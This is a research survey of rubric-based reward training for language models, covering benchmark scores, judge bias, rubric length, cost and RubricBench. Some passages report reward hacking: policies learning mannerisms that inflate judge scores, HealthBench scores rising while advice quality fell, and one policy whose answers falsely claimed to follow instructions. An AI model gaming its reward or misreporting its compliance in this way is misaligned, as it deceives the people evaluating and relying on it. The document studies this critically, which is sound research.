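| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 72.2 | 79.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-14B trained on RubricHub | 70.4 | 79.4 | 69.3 |
| Rubicon-preview | 66.8 | 72.8 | 50.4 |

Models released since January have probably changed the order at the top. The first column also suggests that Creative Writing v3's rubric score has little room left to separate strong models. The first four models score within 5 points of each other on it, but range from 50.5 to 90.8 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They may be closer in writing than in science, but EQ-Bench gives a similar warning about its other rubric score.

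The figures for the remaining two benchmarks, from Huang and colleagues' August 2025 report, are even older and cover only three models. Rubicon scored highest on both, with 79.55 on EQ-Bench 3 and 69.2 on Judgemark v2. The report includes none of the leading proprietary models of the time, so it doesn't show how Rubicon compared with them.

### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval, Collie and IFScale can be scored without a judge. IFEval adds requirements such as a minimum length or a number of bullet points to ordinary requests. Collie uses more intricate constraints, such as a sentence with a fixed number of words and a given word in a given position. IFScale tests how many instructions a model can follow at once by having it write a business report that includes up to 500 specified keywords.

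None of the three benchmarks measures taste, since a dull report with all 500 keywords gets full marks. They are still worth including because a model trained to write warmly may start to ignore instructions, as the creativity-only version of Rubicon did, and a program can detect this regardless of how appealing the prose is.

Rubicon gained 6.1 points on IFScale. One of its printed hard rubrics gives a point for including the word "education", which is almost an IFScale question, so part of this gain may come from practising the test format, though the skill is real, if narrow.

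### What "humanities" means here

Huang and colleagues describe Rubicon's gains as strongest on "humanities-centric tasks". The term "humanities" usually refers to subjects such as history, philosophy and literature. A test of these subjects might ask for an interpretation of a difficult poem, an account of a revolt based on conflicting sources, or the best objection to an argument about free will. Specialists would disagree about some answers but could still recognise a shallow one.

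None of the seven benchmarks tests anything like this. Creative Writing v3 tests whether a model can write literature, not whether it can interpret it. EQ-Bench 3 comes closest because in some tasks a model explains the subtext of a transcript, but the transcripts are of family quarrels or office disputes and require no knowledge of a period or a tradition. Three of the seven test whether a model follows instructions. Elsewhere Huang and colleagues call the benchmarks "humanity-centric", which is more accurate, since the benchmarks mostly measure how human a model's answers seem.

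The same report includes a few tests of general knowledge to check that training did no damage. A chart of results has a row labelled "Humanities", presumably the humanities subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A model can choose the right answer about Kant without being able to write a good essay about him. Rubicon's overall MMLU score hardly changed, from 79.53 to 79.83. The published results therefore don't show whether rubric training makes a model any better at history or philosophy.

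### Two measurements of one model

Li and colleagues tested Rubicon-preview, the released version of the model, for their own comparison. They got far lower results for writing than Huang and colleagues did.

| Benchmark | What decides the score | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | a judge model | 81.89 | 66.8 |
| WritingBench | a judge model | 80.11 | 72.8 |
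| GPQA-Diamond | an answer key | 60.35 | 63.6 |
| IFEval | program code | 81.70 | 82.9 |

The two teams' scores differ by 15.1 points on Creative Writing v3 and 7.3 on WritingBench. Rubicon's reported gains over its base model on these tests are smaller, at 4.1 and 4.5 points. On tests scored by a program or an answer key, the teams differ by only about 1 and 3 points, and Li and colleagues' scores are higher, so they were probably not testing a damaged copy of the model.

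A 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 32 prompts. The most obvious possible cause is a different judge, because these benchmarks let users choose one. EQ-Bench 3, for example, accepts any model with a compatible interface as the judge, so a score means little unless the judge is named. Huang and colleagues describe their evaluation without naming the judge or giving the sampling settings.

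But a stricter judge should have lowered other models' scores as well. Li and colleagues report 81.0 on Creative Writing v3 and 74.1 on WritingBench for DeepSeek V3.1, while Huang and colleagues report 80.1 and 74.1 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. Unless V3.1 is a much better writer than its predecessor, the two teams' scales are roughly the same, and something particular to Rubicon lowered its scores. The cause is unknown, but the judge may have penalized Rubicon's style, or the teams may have generated the answers with different settings. Rubicon writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Li and colleagues tested the standard Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. If they did the same to Rubicon, or cut off its longer texts, that might have hurt its stories more than its answers to IFEval.

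Li and colleagues got nearly the same Creative Writing v3 score for the released Qwen3-14B assistant as Hou and colleagues did, so the benchmark can give stable results. This makes the gap for Rubicon more puzzling.

Rubicon's gain over its base model could still be real. Huang and colleagues presumably tested both models in the same way, and Li and colleagues did not report a score for the base model, so their results can't contradict the gain. Rubicon's ranking among other models is much less certain, because on creative writing it scores slightly above a DeepSeek model in one paper and 14 points below one in the other.

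The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested whether a judge could tell a story from a ruined copy of it, over 180 pairs, before measuring the judge's taste. In a pilot, judges asked for the "more creative" story failed this check in cases where asking for the "better" one led them to pass. A judge that fails such an easy comparison still returns a probability for every pair, so a benchmark built on it would produce normal-looking scores. Few papers on rubric training report such a check.

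### Rubrics on both sides

Most of these benchmarks grade a policy much as rubric training rewards it. If the training judge and the benchmark judge both overrate, say, confident closing lines, the policy will learn to write them and its benchmark score will rise.

Suppose training improves a policy's stories by 2 points, as rated by careful readers, and also adds mannerisms that raise the training judge's score by another 4. A benchmark judge that shared none of the training judge's weaknesses would show a gain of 2 points. One that rewarded the mannerisms half as much as the training judge would show a gain of 4, and a copy of the training judge would show a gain of 6. A developer cannot tell from the benchmark score alone which of these cases applies.

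The overlap can involve the judge, the criteria, or only the format. EQ-Bench's instructions include an example of overlap in the judge. They demonstrate the software with a contest between two Mistral models, in which Mistral Medium 3 is both a contestant and the judge. It beats Mistral Large by 83.7 to 76.8. The result may well be fair, since Medium 3 is the newer model, but the scores alone can't establish that. The original Judgemark reports how much each judge favours itself and related models, with a warning that these figures come from small samples.

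Using a different judge for the test removes self-preference, but the test and the training reward can still share a scoring format. HealthBench, for example, adds up points in much the same way as the usual training reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this kind of score rose while the appropriateness of the medical advice fell by half, even though physicians had written HealthBench's criteria independently of the training rubrics.

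Li and colleagues' table may show the same effect. Their 14-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5 on HealthBench and DeepSeek V3.1 on WritingBench, but trails DeepSeek by more than 10 points on Creative Writing v3. Baichuan-M2, another model trained on rubrics, shows the same pattern against DeepSeek. HealthBench and WritingBench use criteria written for each prompt, as RubricHub does, while Creative Writing v3 applies one shared list to every story. The models trained on rubrics therefore do best where the test most resembles their training. Size could instead explain the pattern, because these models are far smaller than DeepSeek's and good fiction may need a larger model.

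Tkachenko and colleagues handle the problem better than most when they evaluate the rubrics themselves. They score the same answers with their generated rubrics and with rubrics by human experts, then compare the two rankings. They also check the rubrics against people's choices between pairs of answers on a further benchmark. To evaluate the trained model, however, they return to HealthBench, where a model trained on their rubrics scored 4.5% higher than one trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method. This shows that their rubrics prepare a model better for HealthBench, but not whether the model gives better advice.

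Human preferences provide a way to check model judges without relying on another model. *LitBench* tested model judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human preference 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is also the default judge for EQ-Bench 3. This level of agreement is enough to rank two models that differ a lot, but it is weak support for a difference of two or three points, especially if the judge's errors are all biased in the same direction.

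Human votes are also biased. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, argues that visitors to public voting sites often decide within seconds and so favour polish over coherence. It gives the example of a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. For Surge's own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, expert writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons. Surge has a commercial interest in concluding that human experts are needed, but professional writers' judgments after slow reading are much closer than quick votes to what a benchmark of taste should measure.

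Huang and colleagues also collected large-scale human ratings of Rubicon's answers. They write that the standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect these ratings, and conclude that the benchmarks are inadequate. They may be right that readers noticed improvements the benchmarks missed. The mismatch could equally mean that readers did not notice some of the benchmark gains. The ratings would show which explanation is right, but the report gives no figures for them.

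## How the number of criteria affects results

A developer can give each prompt more criteria, add more rubrics to the bank, or train on more prompts. With more criteria per prompt, the judge checks each response on more points. With more rubrics, the policy is trained on more standards overall, but each rollout is still scored only on its own prompt's criteria. More prompts vary what the policy has to write, even if a single rubric covers them all. In RubricHub every prompt has its own rubric, so the number of rubrics equals the number of prompts. Rubicon has about twice as many rubrics as training samples.

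Huang and colleagues report that a policy may exploit a single rubric, but that adding rubrics indiscriminately brings "only marginal gains", whether people or models write them. They give no figures for either finding, and they list the effect of scale and granularity among their open questions. They also ask whether a small amount of training text combined with many rubrics might follow a new scaling law, but they publish figures for only one bank size, which is not enough to show a trend. A proper test would train the same policy on the same prompts with, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rubrics. The controlled experiments below mostly vary the number of criteria per prompt instead.

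### Training with shorter and longer rubrics

Experts don't agree on how long a rubric should be. The paper on the rubric generator *Rubricon* compares four datasets in which expert-written rubrics average between 7.4 and 30.5 criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on health prompts. It scored 34.9% when trained with only the essential criteria and 37.2% with the full rubrics. Leaving out only the pitfalls also gave 37.2%. Training with a bare 1 to 10 rating gave 23.9%, so the essential criteria account for 11.0 of the 13.3 points that the full rubrics gained over it. Essential criteria make up less than a third of the researchers' medical dataset. If the proportion was similar here, the other two thirds or more of the criteria added only 2.3 points.

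The comparison changes the kind of criteria as well as their number. Removing two thirds of the criteria at random would test the effect of number alone, and might well lower the score more. The 2.3-point difference could also be partly chance, because the same paper reports 35.9% elsewhere for what appears to be nearly the same run with full rubrics.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied rubric length over a much wider range and kept the rest of the training set-up unchanged. The table shows four of its six benchmarks. ResearchQA and DRBench test research that involves searching, while GPQA and MMLU-Pro test expert knowledge and reasoning.

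| Criteria per rubric | ResearchQA | DRBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 52.0 | 74.0 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 55.5 | 71.3 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 54.0 | 73.3 |

The paper concludes that long rubrics work better for search tasks and short ones for expert reasoning. But on ResearchQA, rubrics about seven times as long raised the score by only 1.7 points, and rubrics of 15 to 25 criteria scored 8 points lower than the shortest. Length is unlikely to explain that dip. The results probably vary by several points for other reasons, which makes the 1.7-point gain hard to interpret.

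In image generation, *RubricRL* (2025) found steadier gains, with the overall score rising as the number of criteria per prompt went from 4 to 10, then falling slightly at 12. The improvement was clearest for counting objects, placing them and giving them the right colors. Ten criteria is not a sensible target for every kind of prompt, because an image prompt may specify ten such details worth checking separately, while a request for a eulogy specifies far fewer.

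### Nine criteria, three themes

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of criteria affects the training of an agent that answers questions by searching for two or more facts and combining them. A second model writes a few criteria for each step the agent takes, such as a search query, and scores the step against them. The step's reward is the average of those scores. The researchers repeated the training with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 criteria per step.

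The agent did best with three criteria, giving exactly the right answer to 42.8% of questions. It did worse with five or seven and partly recovered with nine. With only 500 test questions, a score near 43% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small differences between the settings are weak evidence that one is better.

Tian and colleagues grouped the criteria for each step by meaning and found that nine criteria covered only about three themes, while the rest were mostly paraphrases. Going from three criteria to nine roughly halved the share of distinct themes, which implies that the six extra criteria added about one theme.

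The best number of criteria for search queries probably doesn't carry over to subjective writing. A query can target the wrong person or repeat an earlier search, but it has no voice, pacing or subtext, and the questions behind the searches have definite answers. The tendency for criteria to paraphrase one another is more likely to carry over, since RubricHub's ankle-surgery rubric also rewards much the same explanation three times.

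### Judging with fewer criteria

Removing criteria from a judge's training data takes less compute than retraining a policy. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that most examples in existing rubric datasets had at least seven criteria. They randomly removed one to three criteria from each example, along with the reasoning about them, and retrained a reward model to choose the better of two answers. Its accuracy was 95.65% with the full rubrics and between 95.23% and 95.70% after the removals.

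The researchers conclude that many of the criteria are redundant. That is plausible for choosing between two answers, but most rubrics still had at least four criteria after the removals, so the test doesn't show that one or two would be enough. An accuracy near 96% also suggests that most pairs were easy. GRPO has to rank eight rollouts from the same policy, which may differ from each other much less than a preferred answer differs from a rejected one.

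Liu, Yan and colleagues then built a method that writes fewer criteria. A model first analyzes both answers on whichever dimensions are relevant, and must quote the passages that support its analysis. A second step turns the differences into a short rubric. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long, heavily formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. A judge with no rubric preferred the report. The judge chose the paragraph when given two criteria: the summary must be complete, and it must contain no unrequested headings or bullet points.

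Across three benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.4% without criteria, 79.0% with criteria written in a single step, and 85.8% with the new criteria. However, the rubric writer sees both answers before writing the criteria. A rubric stored in a bank has to suit rollouts that have not been generated yet, so it may need a wider range of criteria.

The same work includes a rough substitute for the missing curve of results against bank size. Increasing the rubric writer's training set from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised average accuracy only from 85.6% to 86.0%. This nearly flat curve measures how quickly a model learns to write rubrics, so a policy might still learn more from a larger bank.

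*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found larger gains from increasing the number of candidate rubrics that a model writes for each labeled example. The model merges these candidates into one rubric for the whole task, and a judge uses that rubric to compare two images in a single step. The judge agreed with human preferences on 69.8% of pairs with 1 candidate per example, 70.2% with 5, 72.1% with 10 and 74.4% with 20. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from drafting many rubrics before choosing what to keep, not from scoring an answer on 20 criteria.

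Drafting many rubrics could help with stories too, because a later draft may include a quality that earlier drafts missed, but the gain is unlikely to be the same size as it was for images. Even for images, guidance mattered more than the number of drafts. Adding examples of human preferences to the rubric-writing instructions raised accuracy from 70.2% to 85.0%, with five candidates per example in both cases.

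### Why returns diminish

Averaging many criteria reduces error only as far as their errors are independent. Suppose that $K$ criteria all measure the same quality, that each has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)r\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

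In the first expression, $K\sigma^2$ comes from the criteria's own errors and $K(K-1)r\sigma^2$ from the errors they share. Adding criteria shrinks only the $(1-r)/K$ term in the last expression. The table gives the variance as a fraction of the variance with one criterion.

| Criteria | $r=0$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
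| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the criteria's errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the error variance of the average score, relative to that of a single criterion, is 0.44 with 5 criteria and 0.32 with 30, and it never falls below 0.3. Going from 5 to 30 criteria therefore reduces the standard deviation of the error from 66% to 57% of a single criterion's. Averaging 30 such criteria reduces error about as much as averaging three independent ones.

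The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but some correlation is almost inevitable when one judge reads the same text for every criterion. If the judge mistakes fluency for feeling, it may wrongly credit a eulogy for warmth, sincerity and emotional depth together. Similar wording adds to the correlation. Yazdani and colleagues checked which pairs of criteria still gave overlapping verdicts after accounting for each rollout's overall quality. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share that overlapped was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance. Among the least similar pairs, it was within 0.7 points of chance.

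Judging the same criterion more times also stops helping after a point. *RAR^2* (2026) judges each criterion several times to estimate how reliable the verdicts are. Performance stopped improving at about five judgments per criterion. Going from five to seven required 40% more calls to the judge, changed the results by at most 0.54%, and made them worse in three of four settings.

An extra criterion can also do harm if it is much noisier than the others. If two criteria have equal weights and independent errors, and the second has more than three times the error variance of the first, their average is noisier than the first alone. This might explain the slight fall at 12 criteria in *RubricRL*, though *RubricRL* attributes it to redundant or barely relevant criteria in very long rubrics.

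The formula doesn't apply to a criterion that measures something new. If a eulogy rubric has 29 criteria about style and none about facts, a eulogy that invents a naval career loses no points for it. A thirtieth criterion requiring every fact to come from the notes would be more useful than most of the others. The useful length of a rubric therefore depends on how many distinct qualities matter for the task.

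### What to do with near-duplicates

Near-duplicate criteria also distort the weights. If a rubric has three versions of a criterion, each worth 3 points, one idea counts for 9 points in a weighted sum. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, duplicates made up 11.3% of the criteria. Removing their weight did not fix the medical advice, so redundancy was evidently not the main problem there.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) removes redundant criteria while it writes the rubric. Whenever more than two sample answers meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. A filter discards repeats, and the cycle continues until the model produces few new, valid criteria. For open-ended tasks, the method then adjusts the weights so that highly correlated criteria don't count too heavily.

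*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) sorts the criteria into a few broad dimensions, rescales each dimension's scores across the rollouts for a prompt, and gives the dimensions equal weight. A dimension with ten criteria then counts no more than a dimension with one. The drawback is that this also discards the dimensions' original weights, so factual accuracy could count the same as formatting.

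*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues for keeping near-duplicates. Its method has a model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and deletes only exact copies. According to the paper, a quality is probably important if several roles independently arrive at similar criteria, and a model that merged them might introduce its own bias. Tian and colleagues similarly interpret the paraphrases in their rubrics as extra emphasis on important themes. The argument is weaker when one model plays every role, because the repetition may only reflect that model's habits. A developer can also emphasize a quality by raising its weight, which avoids the extra verdict that each paraphrase requires.

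### The cost of thirty criteria

Li and colleagues used 64 prompts per training step and 8 rollouts per prompt, with over 30 criteria per prompt in writing and medicine. At 30 criteria, judging each one separately takes

$$64 \times 8 \times 30 = 15{,}360$$

verdicts per step. One pass through RubricHub's 17,500 or so writing prompts would take about 4.2 million, less whatever program code can check. The researchers name computing cost and delay among the limitations of their method. They rejected a judge with 235 billion parameters partly because it was several times slower than the alternatives. The size of the bank has no effect on the cost of a step, since the judge reads only the rubrics for the current prompts.

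A judge can grade all of a prompt's criteria in a single request, as in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. This reduces 15,360 requests to 512, and the judge reads each story once instead of 30 times. But the verdicts may then influence each other, which would make their errors more correlated and a long rubric less useful.

Extra requests may add little to training time. *RAR^2* runs its repeated judgments in parallel and reports that they add less than 3%, although the developer still has to pay for the computing. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, however, judging was the slowest part of every step.

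Yazdani and colleagues reduce the amount of judging by selecting which criteria to use. Their statistical model of the verdicts predicts how much each criterion would reveal about the current rollouts. Criteria that nearly all rollouts meet, or nearly all fail, reveal little, so the method usually skips them. It judges the most informative criterion, updates its estimate of each rollout's quality, and repeats this until it reaches a set budget.

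A policy trained with a budget of half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained with the ordinary weighted sum and every criterion judged. On medical and science prompts, the method needed 49% fewer judge requests than full judging, and training steps were 23.5% to 28.7% shorter. Compared with using the same statistical method and judging every criterion, the half budget lowered the score by a little over a point, while an 80% budget lowered it by only 0.3 points.

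The choice of criteria mattered. Picking half of them at random lowered the score by 2.3 points with the weighted sum and by 1.6 points with the statistical method. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. None of the four datasets was devoted to creative writing.

A developer could also use shorter rubrics and train on more prompts. The same 15,360 verdicts would cover 192 prompts with 10 criteria each. With a correlation of 0.3, the error variance would rise only from 0.32 to 0.37, and the policy would train on three times as many prompts. It would also have to generate three times as many rollouts, so this approach makes most sense when judging is the main expense.

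*CalibratedRubric* (2026) starts with a pool of candidate criteria and estimates how reliably a judge can apply each one and how well it distinguishes between answers. It then decides together how many criteria to use, which ones to keep and how to weight them, within a budget. The finished rubric can't cover a quality, such as subtext, that no candidate mentions.

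## How the quality of criteria affects results

Researchers broadly agree on what makes a criterion good:

- It is relevant, meaning that it follows from something the request states or implies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes.
- It is atomic, meaning that it checks one thing. If a criterion asks an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and to mention his two terms, it is really two criteria.
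- A judge can check it without looking anything up. A criterion about the capital of Canada should therefore name Ottawa.
- It is independent of the other criteria, so one error doesn't cost points twice.
- It is discriminative, meaning that better answers meet it more often than worse ones.

The Washington and Ottawa examples come from the instructions for writing rubrics that *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave to GPT-4.1. The instructions also suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria, since a criterion that nearly every rollout meets or fails gives little signal. A criterion also has to separate better rollouts from worse ones. One that required an even number of words would split the rollouts roughly in half but would not measure their quality.

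Relevance and discrimination can conflict. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) argues against deriving criteria from sample answers, because comparing them overlooks any requirement that they all meet or all break. If two sample eulogies both get the facts right, the comparison will not produce a criterion about facts, and a policy that later invents a naval career for the deceased will not lose reward for it. Liu and Wang instead have a model write criteria from the task alone. It should keep a criterion only if very different good answers could meet it and it would still be useful for unseen answers. The drawback is that the judge has to keep checking some criteria that have no effect on training for long periods.

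### Physicians' rubrics and generated ones

When Gunjal and colleagues compared different rewards on HealthBench, they also trained a model on the physicians' own rubrics.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Generated with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The 1.1-point difference between the last two rows is too small to show that generated rubrics are better, and Gunjal and colleagues call the results comparable. Even so, one might have expected the physicians' rubrics to produce better results, because physicians also wrote HealthBench's scoring criteria.

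The reference answer seems to matter more than the size of the model that writes the rubric. In a further comparison without reference answers, rubrics from Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to scores of 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%. Rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini led to 32.4% without a reference answer and 35.9% with one. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score without a reference answer, 34.2%, which is close to the physicians' result.

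In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a generic list of only four criteria did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. The four criteria were that the response should be correct, complete, concise and practically useful.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, got a different result when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. Averaged over four training runs each, scores were 72.8 out of 100 with one shared rubric for each type of video, such as live action, and 72.0 with a separate rubric for each request. The difference is small, but it gives no sign that request-specific rubrics are better for this task. The shared rubrics were much less generic than the medical list. GPT-5.4 compared scripts by the untrained policy to write a rubric for each request, and the researchers condensed these into six criteria per video type. Good scripts also have more in common than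 good medical answers do, since most scripts need a coherent plot but the answer to each medical question depends on its own facts. Shared rubrics like some of Rubicon's may therefore be a reasonable choice for creative writing.

### RubricBench and the missing requirements

*RubricBench*, published in March 2026, tests rubrics by how well they help a judge choose the better of two answers. It has 1,147 pairs from existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety. The researchers kept only difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

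Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their versions. Most finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. The researchers tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric the model generated from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table covers five of the seven judges and gives the percentage of pairs in which each chose the better answer.

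| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The gap between generated and human rubrics is 27 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges. Stronger judges don't have a clearly smaller gap.

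Two human evaluators also did worse with generated rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, they chose the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% of the time with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy on these pairs fell from 83% to 54%. The errors therefore come mainly from the rubrics, although people were 9 points more accurate than Gemini with the human-written rubrics, which suggests that the judge also makes mistakes. The study didn't test people without a rubric, so it's unclear whether the generated rubrics misled them or just failed to help.

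Generated rubrics can miss requirements that human rubrics include. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating with a guess. The generated rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% and penalizes one that asks for the rate. Some users might be happy with a clearly labeled assumption, but the generated rubric has no criterion for the missing rate. Similarly, a generated rubric for a safety prompt may list everything that a harmful request asks for but omit the need to refuse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy on these prompts was 25–29% with generated rubrics and 89–91% with human ones.

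Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared generated rubrics with human ones criterion by criterion. Five generation methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one, which the researchers call the hallucination rate. That name is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators left it out. The rate also depends on the rubric's length. If a generated rubric had 15 criteria and included all five of an annotator's, the other 10, or 67%, would still normally be unmatched.

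### More attempts at the same rubric

On *RubricBench*, generating more rubrics did not improve accuracy, even though one rubric might include important requirements that others missed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed around 57%. Having the model revise its rubric didn't help either. After two rounds, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy had gone from 58.0% to 58.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's had fallen from 46.7% to 45.7%.

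By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria to 85.3% with up to eight. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that extra test-time compute helps only when the rubric is sound. However, the two experiments vary different things. Most human rubrics have no more than six criteria, so the experiment with human criteria mainly shows how much accuracy falls when some are removed, not that annotators could keep improving the results by writing more. More strikingly, accuracy was 17 points higher with two human criteria than with complete generated rubrics.

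### What a reference answer adds

Physicians' rubrics did no better than the best generated ones in Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, but on *RubricBench* human rubrics did far better than generated ones. The main reason is probably that models on *RubricBench* are given only the instruction, whereas the model that wrote Gunjal and colleagues' best rubrics was also given a reference answer. A good reference answer to the savings question would ask for the interest rate, and a model could turn that into a criterion. When Gunjal and colleagues withheld the reference answers, their generated rubrics also did worse than the physicians' (32.0% against 34.8%).

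That gap is still only 2.8 points, compared with about 27 on *RubricBench*. Part of the reason is that *RubricBench* deliberately selects misleading pairs. Liu and Wang took 41,388 pairs from ordinary preference datasets and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write rubrics from the instructions alone, then score each answer separately. The preferred answer got the higher score in 73% of pairs, whereas no judge on *RubricBench* did better than about 60% with its own rubric. The two results come from different models, but the selection of pairs probably explains much of the difference.

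The two studies also measure different things, and accuracy on pairs imperfectly predicts how well a rubric will train a policy. Liu and Wang used reinforcement learning to train a rubric generator, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer. Accuracy on pairs rose, but the rubrics agreed less with those of experts. When Liu and Wang trained policies with several reward models, the most accurate pairwise model produced a policy that scored below the untrained model on IFEval and whose answers claimed to follow the instructions.

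Stories and eulogies rarely have a suitable reference answer, so the poor results on *RubricBench* are a reason for caution. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's yes-or-no criteria may not capture quality in creative writing. A developer without a reference answer can still use sample answers to find criteria, but must decide which ones to compare.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

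*Chasing the Tail* argues that developers should compare the best answers they can get, because a reward has to be most accurate at the top of the quality range. The argument starts from a common training objective, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

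Suppose the true quality of the base model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so are the rubric's scores, but the rubric may put the answers in the wrong order. The average true quality after training is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that the rubric scores $u$. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives the most weight to high scores. At $\beta=0.2$, the top tenth of scores has about 40% of the total weight and the bottom tenth has 0.4%.

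The table shows the formula's results for a rubric that ranks all the answers correctly and for two rubrics that each rank half of them in reverse. The average quality before training is 0.5.

| $\beta$ | All correct | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Errors in scoring poor answers hardly matter under strong optimization, because the policy rarely produces such answers by then. When the errors are in scoring good answers, quality rises at first and then falls back towards its starting level. Some rubric training, for example that of Li and colleagues, drops the KL penalty, so the objective does not explicitly keep the policy close to the base model.

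The theory leaves out an important kind of error because it assumes that equally good answers get equal scores. A real judge might prefer one of two equally good eulogies for its confident last line, and the policy could then learn to write confident last lines without writing better eulogies. The formula also describes the best possible policy for a given $\beta$, which real training may not reach.

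Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the idea by giving GPT-4.1 a rubric and two answers and asking it to add or refine criteria that distinguish the answers. The "great" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "good" ones from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the longer version, the researchers scored a pool of answers, used the top two to refine the rubric, and repeated these steps. In one case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response call for urgent imaging, which only one did.

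They then trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on each set of rubrics. The table gives the resulting models' win rates against Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant built on the same base model, and their HealthBench scores, which range from 0 to 100.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | General prompts, win rate | Health, win rate | Finance, win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 30.0 |
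| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 29.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 31.6 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 33.5 |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 35.1 |

One great pair gave better results than one good pair in every column. This is the cleanest comparison because only the quality of the answers changed. Using four pairs helped further, though it probably also made the rubrics longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers for the win rates. The researchers chose this so that the rubrics and the final judge would reflect the same taste, but the win rates therefore measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are more independent evidence.

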